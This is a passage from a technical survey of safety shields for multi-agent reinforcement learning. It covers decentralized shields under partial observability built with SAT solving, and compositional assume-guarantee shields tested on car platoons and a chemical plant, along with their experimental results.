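Xiao and colleagues conclude that dynamic shields increasingly outperform barrier functions as the team grows, because the shields interfere less. The averages fit this trend, but barrier functions were slightly ahead with four agents in both tasks. If the ± figures are standard deviations (the caption calls them variances), the shields' lead with twelve agents is about two standard errors in *simple spread* and less than one in *simple adversary*. The comparison with the penalty baseline is much clearer, at least on safety.

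The shields again allowed no collisions, this time with twelve agents, three times as many as in any earlier test of shields on a learning team. The paper doesn't report k or the group sizes, so it is less clear how the method handled this many agents. With six actions each, twelve agents in a single group have about 2.2 billion joint actions. Either the groups stayed much smaller than that, or the synthesis tool, which processes whole sets of states and actions at once, could handle large groups. Only the first explanation would show that merging and splitting made the method scale.

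The last experiment removed the brake action and used a learned model, a small network trained on 300,000 rollouts collected by the agents. It predicted an agent's next location from its current location, velocity and action. The shielded agents' safety rate stayed above 90 percent and fell by at most 5 percent when the team grew from four agents to eight. The baselines' rates fell by 10 percent in *simple spread* and 20 percent in *simple adversary*. The shielded agents' rewards were no lower than the baselines'. The printed formula for the safety rate counts the steps with a collision, so the figures must refer to the steps without one.

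A safety rate just above 90 percent would mean a collision in almost one step out of ten, whereas the shields with known dynamics had none. Errors in the learned model may explain the difference. But agents without a brake also need longer to stop, so a short horizon is more likely to miss a collision that has become unavoidable. The experiment introduced the learned model and removed the brake at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

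## 2024: agents that observe different things

The 2022 method works only if all agents can compute the same label at every time step, which agents with limited vision often can't do. In 2024, Melcer and colleagues removed this requirement. In their new method, each shield uses only what its own agent observes, and the agents still exchange no messages. However, the method sometimes fails to find a shield where one may exist, and the shields it does find can be very restrictive.

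### A team without a common view

The standard model for such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a tuple of nine parts:

(N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, R, {Ωⁱ}, O, H, γ)

The agents N, states S, individual actions Aⁱ, transition function P and discount factor γ have the same meaning as in a Markov game. H is the number of time steps, and R is a single reward that the whole team shares. Ωⁱ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action leads to a new state. The agents never see the state itself. One agent may see what another misses, and possibly no agent sees everything that matters for safety.

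A single observation may not give an agent enough information, so its policy usually depends on its history, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Amato notes that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. But the number of history-based policies grows very quickly with the number of time steps. With two actions, two observations and four time steps, an agent has 15 possible observation histories and therefore 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and two agents have about a billion combinations. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential, while a fully observable Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time.

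The 2022 shields stop working in this setting because of how they assign right of way. Suppose blue can see two cells ahead, orange can see only one, and there is one free cell between them. Blue can compute their distance and look up its allowed actions. Orange can't see blue, so it has no label to look up, and if it guesses wrong, both agents could have right of way at once.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) shows how to shield a single agent that observes only part of its environment. The method needs a model of all possible transitions, but not their probabilities or the rewards. Melcer and colleagues explain that the shield tracks the set of states the environment might be in, but that such methods cannot coordinate several agents. Two agents with different observations would track different sets, and neither set determines what the other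 agent will do.

### What the individual shields must guarantee

Melcer and colleagues describe the abstraction as a transition system (Q, Q₀, A, δ) with abstract states Q, possible initial states Q₀ and joint actions A. For a state q and a joint action a, δ(q, a) is the set of possible next states. A joint action is legal in q if this set is not empty, and q is a deadlock if no joint action is legal there. The safety rule is a set of bad states. For each agent i, obsⁱ(q) is the set of observations the agent might receive in q.

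An individual shield DSⁱ maps each observation of agent i to a set of allowed actions. It has no internal state, unlike the shields of 2022. The problem is to find one shield per agent that together satisfy two conditions:

1. The agents never reach a bad state as long as they take only allowed actions.
2. In every state the agents can reach, and for all observations o¹, …, oⁿ they might receive there, the set DS¹(o¹) × … × DSⁿ(oⁿ) is not empty and contains only legal joint actions.

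The second condition requires every combination of allowed actions to be legal in every reachable state. This rules out deadlocks, but a ban on deadlocks alone would be too weak, because it requires only one allowed joint action to be legal in each reachable state. Suppose two robots carry a table, and the model has a next state only if both move left or both move right. If each shield allows both directions, two of the four joint actions are legal, so there is no deadlock. The model never reaches a bad state either, because the other two joint actions have no next state. But the robots choose independently, so one may go left while the other goes right, and the model doesn't describe what happens then.

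As before, the guarantee depends on a conservative abstraction, which must now cover observations too. Every real observation must correspond to one that obsⁱ lists for that state. The designer can merge many positions where agents are distant into one "far apart" state, provided the model includes every arrangement that could follow. Merging too much can make synthesis impossible. If one state covers every distance of two cells or more, the model treats agents ten cells apart as if they could collide in the next step. Melcer and colleagues call choosing the level of detail an art.

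### The naive algorithm

The method again starts with a centralized shield CS, which gives the safe joint actions CS(q) for each state. The simplest way to split it has three steps:

1. For each state q, choose a Cartesian set of joint actions A¹(q) × … × Aⁿ(q) that lies within CS(q).
2. For each agent i and observation o, let DSⁱ(o) be the intersection of the sets Aⁱ(q) over all states q in which the agent might observe o.
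3. Report failure if any DSⁱ(o) is empty.

If the third step succeeds, the shields are safe. For any true state q, each agent's allowed actions are a subset of those chosen for q, so every combination lies in CS(q).

Suppose, for example, that both agents in the six-cell corridor can see only adjacent cells, and blue is somewhere to the left of orange. Agents that cannot see each other can collide only if exactly one free cell lies between them and both enter it. For each of the four possible middle cells, the algorithm must choose which agent may enter. It could let blue enter cells 2 and 3, and orange cells 4 and 5. Blue may then move right from cell 2 when it sees no one, but not from cell 3, even if orange is far away in cell 6. Melcer and colleagues' method would produce a shield from any of the 16 possible choices, because "stay" is always safe for both agents when they can't see each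 other.

Without such a fallback, the choice matters. Melcer and colleagues give an example with two agents, two actions a₀ and a₁, and two states. In state s₀ the agents must choose the same action, and in s₁ they must choose different ones. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 can't. Each state has two possible Cartesian sets, each containing a single joint action, which gives four ways to choose:

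| Joint action in s₀ | Joint action in s₁ | Actions left for agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₀, a₀) | (a₀, a₁) | none | failure |
| (a₀, a₀) | (a₁, a₀) | a₀ | success |
| (a₁, a₁) | (a₀, a₁) | a₁ | success |
| (a₁, a₁) | (a₁, a₀) | none | failure |

The naive algorithm might make agent 1 always choose a₀. Agent 2 would then have to choose a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, which it can't do because both states look the same to it. The solution is to fix agent 2's action in advance and let agent 1, which can tell the states apart, adapt to it.

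An arbitrary choice works half the time here. With 20 independent pairs of states like this, arbitrary choices would work about once in a million attempts. Trying all combinations is also impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Choosing with a satisfiability solver

Melcer and colleagues therefore turn the choice into a satisfiability (SAT) problem. The task in SAT is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. SAT is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, but modern solvers handle many very large ones.

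For each state q, the formula uses a list M(q) of all maximal Cartesian sets, meaning those to which no individual action can be added safely. The 2022 greedy algorithm finds only one. The new procedure starts with the set of all joint actions. For each unsafe joint action, it replaces every set containing that action with one copy per agent, each without that agent's part of the action. It drops any set contained in another. In the corridor with one free cell between the agents, the only unsafe joint action is (right, left), so the procedure ends with two sets, one without "right" for blue and one without "left" for orange.

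The formula has two kinds of variables:

choose(q, d): the agents use the Cartesian set d in state q

allow(i, o, a): agent i may take action a after observation o

It also has three constraints:

1. For every state q, exactly one choose(q, d) is true.
2. If choose(q, d) is true and d leaves out action a for agent i, then allow(i, o, a) is false for every observation o that agent i might receive in q.
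3. For every agent i and observation o, at least one allow(i, o, a) is true.

Without the first constraint, the solver could choose nothing and allow every action. The second extends each prohibition to all observations that the state can produce, as the intersection does in the naive algorithm. The third ensures that every agent always has at least one allowed action.

The two-state example has four "choose" variables and six "allow" variables. If the solver picks (a₀, a₀) in s₀, the second constraint forbids a₁ for agent 2, and the third requires a₀ to remain allowed. The second constraint therefore rules out (a₀, a₁) in s₁, which leaves (a₁, a₀). The solver finds one of the two successful choices without trying the others.

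Real instances are larger but often easy to solve. On the grid maps from the earlier experiments, the abstraction has 52,670 states but only 55,384 "choose" variables, so almost every state has a single maximal Cartesian set. The solver has to decide which agent gives way only in the few other states. Melcer and colleagues report that splitting the shield for these maps took 0.8 seconds on a laptop.

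### When the solver finds no solution

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), an earlier summary of the work, states that the solver either finds a solution or confirms that none exists. That confirmation applies only to the encoded problem, with its particular abstraction and observations. For example, if agent 1 also couldn't tell s₀ from s₁, each agent would have to act the same way in both states, so their actions couldn't match in one state and differ in the other.

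A decentralized shield may still exist in such a case. Agents that remember earlier observations may be able to tell the states apart, or a finer abstraction may show that some joint actions are safe. The general problem is undecidable, so any algorithm that always stops must sometimes miss a shield that exists.

The encoding can also fail because of a state that the agents could avoid. Suppose a team can go through a left door or a right door. Behind the left door neither agent can tell s₀ from s₁, while behind the right door every action is safe. The centralized shield allows both doors, because a controller that sees the state can handle either room. The formula has no solution, since it requires safe actions in the left room too. But two shields that allow only the right door would satisfy both conditions of the original problem. A designer could find them by marking the left room as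 unsafe and starting again, though the published algorithm doesn't do this.

### A short memory

To let shields use past observations, Melcer and colleagues replace each observation with the sequence of that observation and the H before it. The rest of the method stays the same. The agents store their recent observations and look up the whole sequence. Early in an episode the sequence is shorter, and the algorithm accounts for the possible initial states.

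One step of history is enough to solve the particle task in which agents see only positions. Current positions don't reveal velocity, so the shield without history has to find an action safe at every possible velocity, and both algorithms fail. Two successive positions determine the velocity, and both algorithms then succeed. The 2022 shields didn't need this added history because they tracked velocity in their internal state.

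Longer histories also leave fewer states that match what an agent has observed, so the shield can allow more actions. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. For Flashlight, a new task on a 6 by 6 grid, Melcer and colleagues report these costs:

| Steps of history | SAT variables | Time to split the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 1 | 602,990 | 3 seconds |
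| 2 | 25,841,806 | 273 seconds |

On a 10 by 10 grid, one step of history requires 5.8 million variables and takes 53 seconds, and Melcer and colleagues did not attempt two steps. These times exclude computing the centralized shield, which they say often takes much longer than splitting it.

Each of Yang and Yoshida's local shields uses a different kind of memory, tracking which states of a global shield are consistent with everything its agent has observed so far. In their example, two agents see nothing, so every observation is the same. The designer lists the safe states for each of three steps, and the shields guide both agents to their targets without a collision.

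Their approach can still run out of safe actions while the agents are moving. In tests with agents acting at random on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, their more permissive shield ran out in 32.5 percent of runs with two blind agents, and in none when the two agents could see one cell around them. With three agents, it ran out in 41.4 percent of runs when they could see one cell and in 2.2 percent when they could see two. A more conservative shield never ran out, but at most 5.5 percent of its runs ended with all agents at their targets. The 2024 method detects a lack of safe actions during synthesis, before any agent moves.

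### Which methods find a shield

Melcer and colleagues tested the algorithms on the 2022 tasks and two new ones, all with two agents. In Nearby-Obs, the agents move on the same four maps but see each other only when they are at most two cells apart, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Otherwise, each sees only its own position.

Flashlight is harder because agents see only directly adjacent cells and must move at every step, so neither can wait for the other to pass. Each agent has a flashlight that makes the other visible up to five cells away for one time step and then needs several steps to recharge. If an agent's light is on and it sees nobody, it can infer that the other is more than five cells away.

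| Task | 2022 method | Naive algorithm | SAT algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maps, full observation | yes | yes | yes |
| Particles, positions and velocities | yes | yes | yes |
| Particles, positions only | yes | with one step of history | with one step of history |
| Nearby-Obs | no | yes | yes |
| Flashlight | no | no | yes |

The 2022 method fails on Nearby-Obs because the agents don't share a label, but Nearby-Obs is an easy test of the new method. Two agents that can't see each other are at least three cells apart, so no pair of moves can make them collide in the next step. All states that look the same to an agent therefore allow the same actions, and the intersection removes none of them.

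In Flashlight, agents that can't see each other may be two cells apart and forced to move. Tripakis and Amato (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, say that such agents must decide on a protocol in advance. One protocol is a one-way loop that passes through every cell once. Two agents that start in different cells and follow the loop never enter the same cell or swap places. But an agent following it has only one allowed direction whenever it sees nobody, which is most of the time.

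### Returns with limited vision

Melcer and colleagues trained independent learners in all tasks. In Nearby-Obs and Flashlight, the learners used a recurrent neural network, which can remember past observations. The numbers are not comparable with those from 2022 because the returns are discounted and the agents no longer take random actions during evaluation. The table shows results for Nearby-Obs with random starting positions, averaged over 50 seeds with standard errors. It counts violations over 100 test episodes, and no shielded agent committed any.

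| Map | No shield | Violations without a shield | Centralized | SAT | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5.6 ± 8.8 | 113.4 | 61.8 ± 5.4 | 45.0 ± 7.3 | 61.1 ± 5.7 |
| Pentagon | −42.0 ± 4.3 | 56.9 | −6.0 ± 9.2 | −25.1 ± 9.3 | −31.3 ± 6.1 |
| MIT | −43.5 ± 6.6 | 159.8 | −44.2 ± 3.4 | −42.2 ± 3.9 | −42.4 ± 3.7 |
| SUNY | −49.0 ± 0.0 | 146.4 | −49.0 ± 0.0 | −49.0 ± 0.0 | −49.0 ± 0.0 |

On ISR, the shielded agents earned returns between 45.0 and 61.8, compared with 5.6 for unshielded agents, which broke the rule more than once per episode. ISR is the only random-start map whose results Melcer and colleagues report in the main text, and the only one where any method learned the task well. On SUNY, every version earned the same return in every run, which suggests that the agents never reached their targets. The safety result holds on all four maps, but there is evidence that shields improve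 learning only on ISR and, less clearly, Pentagon.

Melcer and colleagues argue that, when both algorithms succeed, their shields should perform equally well apart from chance. The 16-point gap on ISR is consistent with this, since it is less than two standard errors. With fixed starting positions on Pentagon, however, agents with the SAT shield earned 48.5 and agents with the naive shield earned −2.4, a gap of more than four standard errors. The experimental setup may explain this gap. Melcer and colleagues generated a different random shield for each seed, but when the naive algorithm failed with random choices, as it often did, they used a fixed shield instead. A single poor shield could therefore have affected many runs.

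### What a longer recharge costs

In Flashlight, the difficulty depends on how long the flashlight takes to recharge. The table shows average returns with random starting positions over 10 seeds:

| Grid | Recharge steps | SAT, no history | SAT, one step | SAT, two steps | Centralized | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 by 6 | 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
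| 6 by 6 | 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 by 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 by 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 by 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |
| 10 by 10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | | 38.9 | 49.8 (6.4) |

Without history, the shielded return drops sharply to −20.6 when the recharge time on the smaller grid rises from four steps to five. One step of history raises it to 56.0, and two steps raise it to 67.1. The shields do not account for the recharge time, because the abstraction leaves out the battery charge and only allows for the light failing to turn on. The agents do worse with a longer recharge time because they can use the light less often and have to follow the fixed protocol for longer.

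Tripakis and Amato describe how history helps. While the light is on, an agent knows whether the other is close and may have many safe actions. One step after the light goes out, the other agent can have moved only one cell, so little uncertainty remains. After another step, the other agent could be in more positions, and the shield has to become conservative. A shield with one step of history covers only the first step after the light goes out, so if the recharge is long, the agents follow the protocol most of the time.

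Even with history, preventing every violation can greatly reduce reward. With six recharge steps on the small grid, unshielded agents earned 83.5 and broke the rule about once in 18 episodes. Shielded agents with one step of history never broke it but earned 30.0. On the large grid with four recharge steps, one step of history was not enough, and the agents earned −55.1. Melcer and colleagues report this result in an appendix, while the main text covers only up to three recharge steps. Their summary that shielded agents perform about as well as unshielded ones is fair for the tasks with full observation, but not for Flashlight with a long recharge.

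Part of this loss may be avoidable. The SAT formula requires only that some action remains after every observation, so the solver can return a shield that barely satisfies it even if a much more permissive one exists. Melcer and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of shields or improving them with information from training, but leave both to future work.

Melcer and colleagues also counted hundreds of thousands of violations of the rule by unshielded agents during training. Many came from the random actions that learners take to explore, so a low violation rate in test episodes understates how many violations the shields prevent.

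### Can a centralized shield make learning harder?

In the 2022 particle task with positions only, agents with decentralized shields earned more than agents with a centralized shield. This was unexpected, because a centralized shield allows at least as many joint actions as the decentralized one derived from it. Melcer and colleagues repeated the task in 2024 with 50 seeds and the new way of measuring returns. With random starts, agents earned between 26.0 and 28.8 under the three decentralized versions and 29.7 ± 3.8 under the centralized one, so neither kind of shield had a clear advantage.

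They suggest that a centralized shield makes the environment look unstable to independent learners, whose environment already changes as the other agents learn. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) notes that such changes make independent algorithms slow to adapt, although *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that these algorithms can still perform well in practice.

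A centralized shield can add to this problem. Suppose blue is in cell 2 of the corridor, orange is in cell 4, and blue proposes to move right. If orange proposes to stay, the shield lets blue move. If orange proposes to move left, the shield may hold blue back and penalize it. Blue can therefore get different results from the same action in the same position, and how often it gets each result changes as orange learns. A decentralized shield treats blue's action the same way whatever orange proposes.

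The particle task doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its decentralized shields also use earlier positions, while the learners have no memory. Whether a shield allows an action can therefore still depend on things the learner can't observe, though no longer on what the other agent proposes in the same step.

Flashlight gives mixed evidence. On the large grid with two recharge steps and random starts, agents with one step of history earned 57.2 ± 2.4, while agents with the centralized shield earned 16.9 ± 14.3, a gap of almost three standard errors. With fixed starts, the centralized shield led 55.3 to 45.7, and it also led at every recharge time on the small grid. A more direct test would show each learner which of its actions the centralized shield currently allows and check whether the shield's disadvantage disappears. Melcer and colleagues did not run such a test, and they present their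 explanation only as a possibility.

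## 2024 and 2025: local shields that rely on other agents' guarantees

The decentralized shields of 2022 and 2024 start from a centralized shield for the whole team. Asger Horn Brorholt, Kim Guldstrand Larsen and Christian Schilling of Aalborg University avoid computing a centralized shield in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (preprint October 2024, revised June 2025). They compute one small shield per agent over the few variables it observes, and each computation may rely on guarantees from other agents' shields.

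Brorholt and colleagues add a way to avoid the joint safety game. They write that earlier individual shields were either not truly safe or needed communication among all agents, but the earlier splitting method of Melcer and colleagues is safe and needs no messages.

### A platoon in which most cars cannot protect themselves

The main example is a line of n cars, numbered from back to front. The environment drives car n, at the front, and a learning agent drives each of the others. Let vᵢ be the speed of car i and dᵢ the gap between car i and car i + 1. Once a second, each agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can also reverse. When a gap closes to 0, both cars enter a damaged state, in which they come to a standstill and their agents can no longer control them. The rule for the team is

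0 < dᵢ < 200 for every i from 1 to n − 1

Car i observes only vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁ and dᵢ. Its obvious local rule is 0 < dᵢ < 200, which covers only the gap ahead. If every car satisfies its local rule, the team satisfies the shared rule.

Only car 1 can have a local shield for this rule, because no car is behind it. For any other car i, car i − 1 might run into it at any moment, and car i can't get out of the way because there is a car in front of it. Once damaged, car i stands still, and the car ahead may reverse into it. Observing the gap behind would not help, because car i still could not prevent the crash.

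However, the car behind has a shield too, and that shield prevents the crash. The designer can therefore compute car i's shield in a model without rear-end collisions. The shield for car 1, at the back, needs no assumption and guarantees that car 1 never hits car 2. With this guarantee, the designer can compute a shield for car 2, then one for car 3, and so on up to car n − 1. Brorholt and colleagues point out that human drivers reason in the same way.

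For example, suppose car i follows car i + 1, both at 10 m/s, and car i + 1 brakes as hard as it can until it is reversing at 10 m/s. If car i brakes at the same time, the gap never shrinks. If car i keeps its speed for one second before braking, the gap shrinks by 20 metres in total, and if it accelerates for that second, the gap shrinks by 42 metres. The shield would therefore let car i keep its speed only if the gap is more than 20 metres, and accelerate only if it is more than 42.

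### What the local model leaves out

Brorholt and colleagues build agent i's local model by projecting the joint model onto the variables that agent i observes. The local model contains a step from observation o to observation o′ under action aᵢ if some joint state that agent i observes as o can lead to one it observes as o′ when it takes aᵢ and the other agents take some combination of actions. The shield therefore has to be safe for every value the hidden variables could have and every action the other agents could take.

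The team loses the ability to coordinate because every other agent counts as an opponent in a local game, whereas in the joint game the solver can keep two agents apart by restricting both. Brorholt and colleagues use "coordination" to mean an agreement at design time about who does what, not messages at run time. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem as one of projecting a centralized shield, but the 2024 method projects the model, before any shield exists.

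The local rule must also count an observation as safe only if every joint state that looks the same to the agent is safe. In the earlier example of two vehicles at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, suppose each vehicle can observe only its own position. If one safe matching state were enough, being on the bridge would count as safe because the other vehicle might be elsewhere, and both shields would let their vehicles enter. Under the strict rule, neither vehicle may ever enter.

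Brorholt and colleagues prove that local shields computed this way keep the team safe without any assumptions about other agents. But such shields often don't exist, as in the platoon example.

### The assume-guarantee rule and its proof

Researchers developed assume-guarantee reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s to verify concurrent programs. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G if assumption A holds. In the standard chain, C₁ guarantees G₁ without any assumption, C₂ guarantees G₂ assuming G₁, and so on until the last component guarantees the property of the whole system. In verification the components are finished programs, but in shielding the designer knows only the guarantees and has to compute components that satisfy them.

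Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in an order from 1 to n and give each agent i a local rule φᵢ, such that all the local rules together imply the team's rule. Let T be the joint model. Let T[φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁] be the same model with only those joint actions after which the agents can still keep φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ for ever. For agent 1, this is simply T. The theorem is:

If each agent i's shield enforces φᵢ in the projection of T[φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁] onto agent i's variables, then the n shields together enforce all the rules φ₁ to φₙ in T.

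The proof goes through the agents in order:

1. Agent 1's local model contains a matching step for everything that can happen in T. Its shield keeps φ₁ against all of these steps, so it also keeps φ₁ in the real team, whatever the others do.
2. Suppose the shields of agents 1 to i − 1 together keep φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁. Any joint action they allow is then one after which these rules can still hold for ever, so it is also in T[φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁].
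3. The designer built agent i's shield to keep φᵢ against everything in T[φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁]. The real team does only some of these things, so the shield still works.
4. Repeating this up to agent n shows that the team keeps all the rules.

As with every shield, the team must start in a state from which each local shield can keep its rule. The theorem also requires that the shields together always leave at least one joint action available. Each shield restricts only its own agent, so the allowed joint actions are the Cartesian product of the agents' allowed actions. This set can contain an impossible joint action only if the model excludes some combinations, as with the two robots that can move a table only in the same direction.

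Read literally, the theorem still involves the joint game, because T[φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁] is the joint model under a centralized shield for the earlier rules. The designer avoids that game by knowing what the assumption means for agent i's few variables. In the platoon, it means only that nobody hits car i from behind, so the designer can leave that event out of a model with three variables. If the local model includes events that could never happen, step 3 still holds, but the shield is stricter than necessary.

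### Why the assumptions must not form a circle

Suppose the two vehicles at the bridge can now see each other. Each can wait or go, and each has the local rule that the two must never be on the bridge together. The only unsafe joint action is (go, go).

If the designer computes each shield by assuming that the other vehicle keeps the rule, neither local model includes (go, go). "Go" is then always safe in both models, so both shields allow it and the vehicles can crash. Each computation is correct given its assumption, but each assumption relies on a shield computed from the other assumption, so the reasoning is circular and does not prove that the vehicles are safe.

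| Assumptions | Vehicle 1 may | Vehicle 2 may | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | wait | wait | safe, but nobody crosses |
| Each relies on the other | wait or go | wait or go | crash possible |
| Only vehicle 2 relies on vehicle 1 | wait | wait or go | safe |

If the agents are ordered and each relies only on the guarantees of those before it, vehicle 1 can't rely on anyone, so it must wait. Vehicle 2 can rely on vehicle 1 waiting, so it may always go. The order works like the fixed right of way in the 2022 shields. Reversing the order gives vehicle 1 the right of way, but no order lets the vehicles take turns. To use circular assumptions safely, a designer needs a proof that covers all the guarantees at once, as in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

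The order also has a drawback in the platoon. Car i may rely on the cars behind it but not on the car ahead, which comes later in the order. Car i therefore has no guarantee that car i + 1 won't hit car i + 2 and stop dead. At 10 m/s, car i needs 25 metres to stop behind a stationary car even if it brakes at once, but almost no gap behind a car that only brakes. If the local model includes such crashes, the shield must keep larger gaps than the earlier calculation suggests. Letting car i also rely on the car ahead would make the guarantees circular. Brorholt and colleagues do not discuss this case.

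### Seconds instead of hours

With speeds in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, one car's local game has 16 × 16 × 201, or about 51,000, combinations of the two speeds and the gap. The joint game for three cars has about 165 million combinations of three speeds and two gaps. For ten cars it would have about 6 × 10³² combinations.

Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents, after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 percent complete. They could compute a joint shield only after lowering the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50.

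| Shield | Maximum gap | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, three cars | 200 m | stopped after 12 hours |
| Joint, three cars | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| Local | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| Local | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

All the cars have the same local game, so one local shield works for the whole platoon. Brorholt and colleagues used the 6.5-second shield for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars, and it would work just as well for a hundred cars.

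Their other case study is less symmetric. A chemical plant has ten production units, each with a storage tank and an agent that controls three inflows. Some inflows come free from other units, and others come from external providers whose prices vary. Two consumers, A and B, draw material with varying demand. The flow through each pipe varies randomly between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. Every half second the agents decide which inflows to open, but they can't stop the outflows. No tank may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run dry.

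Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because consumer A's demand can be twice what the unit's single external provider can deliver. It also needs material from other units, so those must not run dry either. Brorholt and colleagues therefore give every unit the local rule 0 < vᵢ < 50, where vᵢ is now the volume in its tank. Units 1 to 3 rely on no other units, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to units 9 and 10. The local rules are stricter than the original one, which let units 1 to 8 run dry.

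Only two shields are needed, one for units with one outflow and one for units with two, and computing them took less than a second. A joint shield would have to cover ten tanks and, by the paper's count of nine actions per agent, 9¹⁰ or about 3.5 billion joint actions. (Three inflows that are each open or closed give only eight combinations, but this barely changes the comparison.) Brorholt and colleagues consider computing a joint shield infeasible.

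### Training one agent after another

The same kind of ordering can simplify learning. In cascading learning, agents learn one at a time, so each trains in an environment that will not change later.

Brorholt and colleagues say that agent i depends on agent j if a change in agent j's policy alone can change the probability of something agent i observes. The algorithm draws a graph of these dependencies for the shielded team and then repeats three steps:

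1. Find an agent that depends on no untrained agent. If there is none, the dependencies form a circle and the algorithm stops with an error.
2. Train this agent to minimize its own cost. The agents already trained follow their final policies, and the others act at random, which makes no difference to this agent.
3. Fix the trained policy and remove the agent from the graph.

The shields help here by removing dependencies. Without them, car i is affected by the car ahead, which it follows, and by the car behind, which may hit it. Neighbouring cars then depend on each other, so the algorithm cannot start. With shields, no car hits car i from behind, so it depends only on the cars ahead. Training can start with the car directly behind the environment's car and move towards the back, the opposite direction to the assumptions in the safety proof. In the plant, the shields guarantee that upstream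 units never run dry, so only the consumers' demand affects units 9 and 10. These units train first, and the order then runs back to unit 1.

Brorholt and colleagues prove two results about the trained policies. The first is that each agent has the same probability of going through any given sequence of observations and actions during training as in the finished team. This is because the agents it depends on already have their final policies, and the others can't affect what it observes.

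The second is that the policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can lower one agent's cost without raising another's. The proof assumes that each agent has a unique best policy for its own cost and that training finds it. In any other combination of policies, the first agent in the training order whose policy differs must have a higher cost, because everything it depends on is unchanged and its new policy is worse than its best one.

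Both assumptions are strong, because learning algorithms rarely guarantee the best policy and ties are common. For example, agent 1 might receive a penalty of 5 for either of two actions, while agent 2 receives a penalty of 1 after one of them and 10 after the other. Agent 1 trains first and has no reason to prefer the action that suits agent 2. If it picks the other one, the team's total penalty is 15 instead of 6.

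Even with both assumptions, a Pareto-optimal result can have a total cost far above the minimum. If an action lowers agent 1's cost by 1 but raises agent 2's by 10, agent 1 still learns to take it under cascading learning. In the platoon, a car near the front has no reason to drive smoothly for the benefit of the cars behind it. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that each policy is selfish and that the team's result may not be optimal.

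### Costs and violations

The experiments compared cascading learning with a centralized policy that chooses all agents' actions at once and with MAPPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm for teams. The first two used the local shields and the learning method of UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that divides the state space into progressively finer cells. MAPPO had no shield and received a penalty for each step in an unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues chose the penalty by starting at 100 and doubling it until safety got worse again, which gave 1,600 for the platoon and 25,600 for the plant. They repeated every experiment ten times and evaluated each policy over 1,000 episodes. Cascading learning had the same total number of training episodes as the other methods but had to divide them among its agents.

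A car's cost is the sum of its distances to the car ahead over 100 seconds, so agents should follow as closely as is safe. On the ten-car platoon, the centralized policy did not improve with more training. Cascading learning converged quickly to a cost as low as 26,435. One car can't accumulate more than 20,000 without breaking the rule, so 26,435 must be the total for the nine agents, an average gap of about 29 metres.

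The best MAPPO policy reached a lower cost, 16,854, or about 19 metres per gap, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Other MAPPO runs did far worse, often ending training with costs above 100,000, mostly from violation penalties. Shielded policies never broke the rule during evaluation, while unshielded ones became safer with training but still had a significant number of violations.

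In the plant, the cost is the money spent on external providers:

| Method | Shield | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning | yes | 172 |
| Centralized learning | yes | 292 |
| MAPPO | no | 291 |

Here cascading learning was about 41 percent cheaper than either alternative, and MAPPO gained nothing from being allowed to break the rule.

The centralized policy had the same shields as the cascading agents, so its poor results are probably due to the size of the learning problem. Nine cars have 19,683 joint actions, compared with three for a single car. The comparison with MAPPO is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in learning algorithm and training order as well as the shield. Brorholt and colleagues did not report running MAPPO with the local shields, which would have separated these effects. The results also don't show how much reward is lost by using local shields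 instead of a joint shield, because no joint shield was available for ten cars.

### Where the local games stay small

At run time, a car needs its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which it could measure with its own sensors. A plant unit needs only the volume in its tank and a shared clock, which the learned policy uses to anticipate changes in price and demand. No agent has to know what the others observe or intend. The 2022 shields require more, because their agents need a common label, but here each local rule must still concern things the agent can observe. The shields have no memory, so they can't infer a speed from two successive positions, unlike the 2024 shields with a short history.

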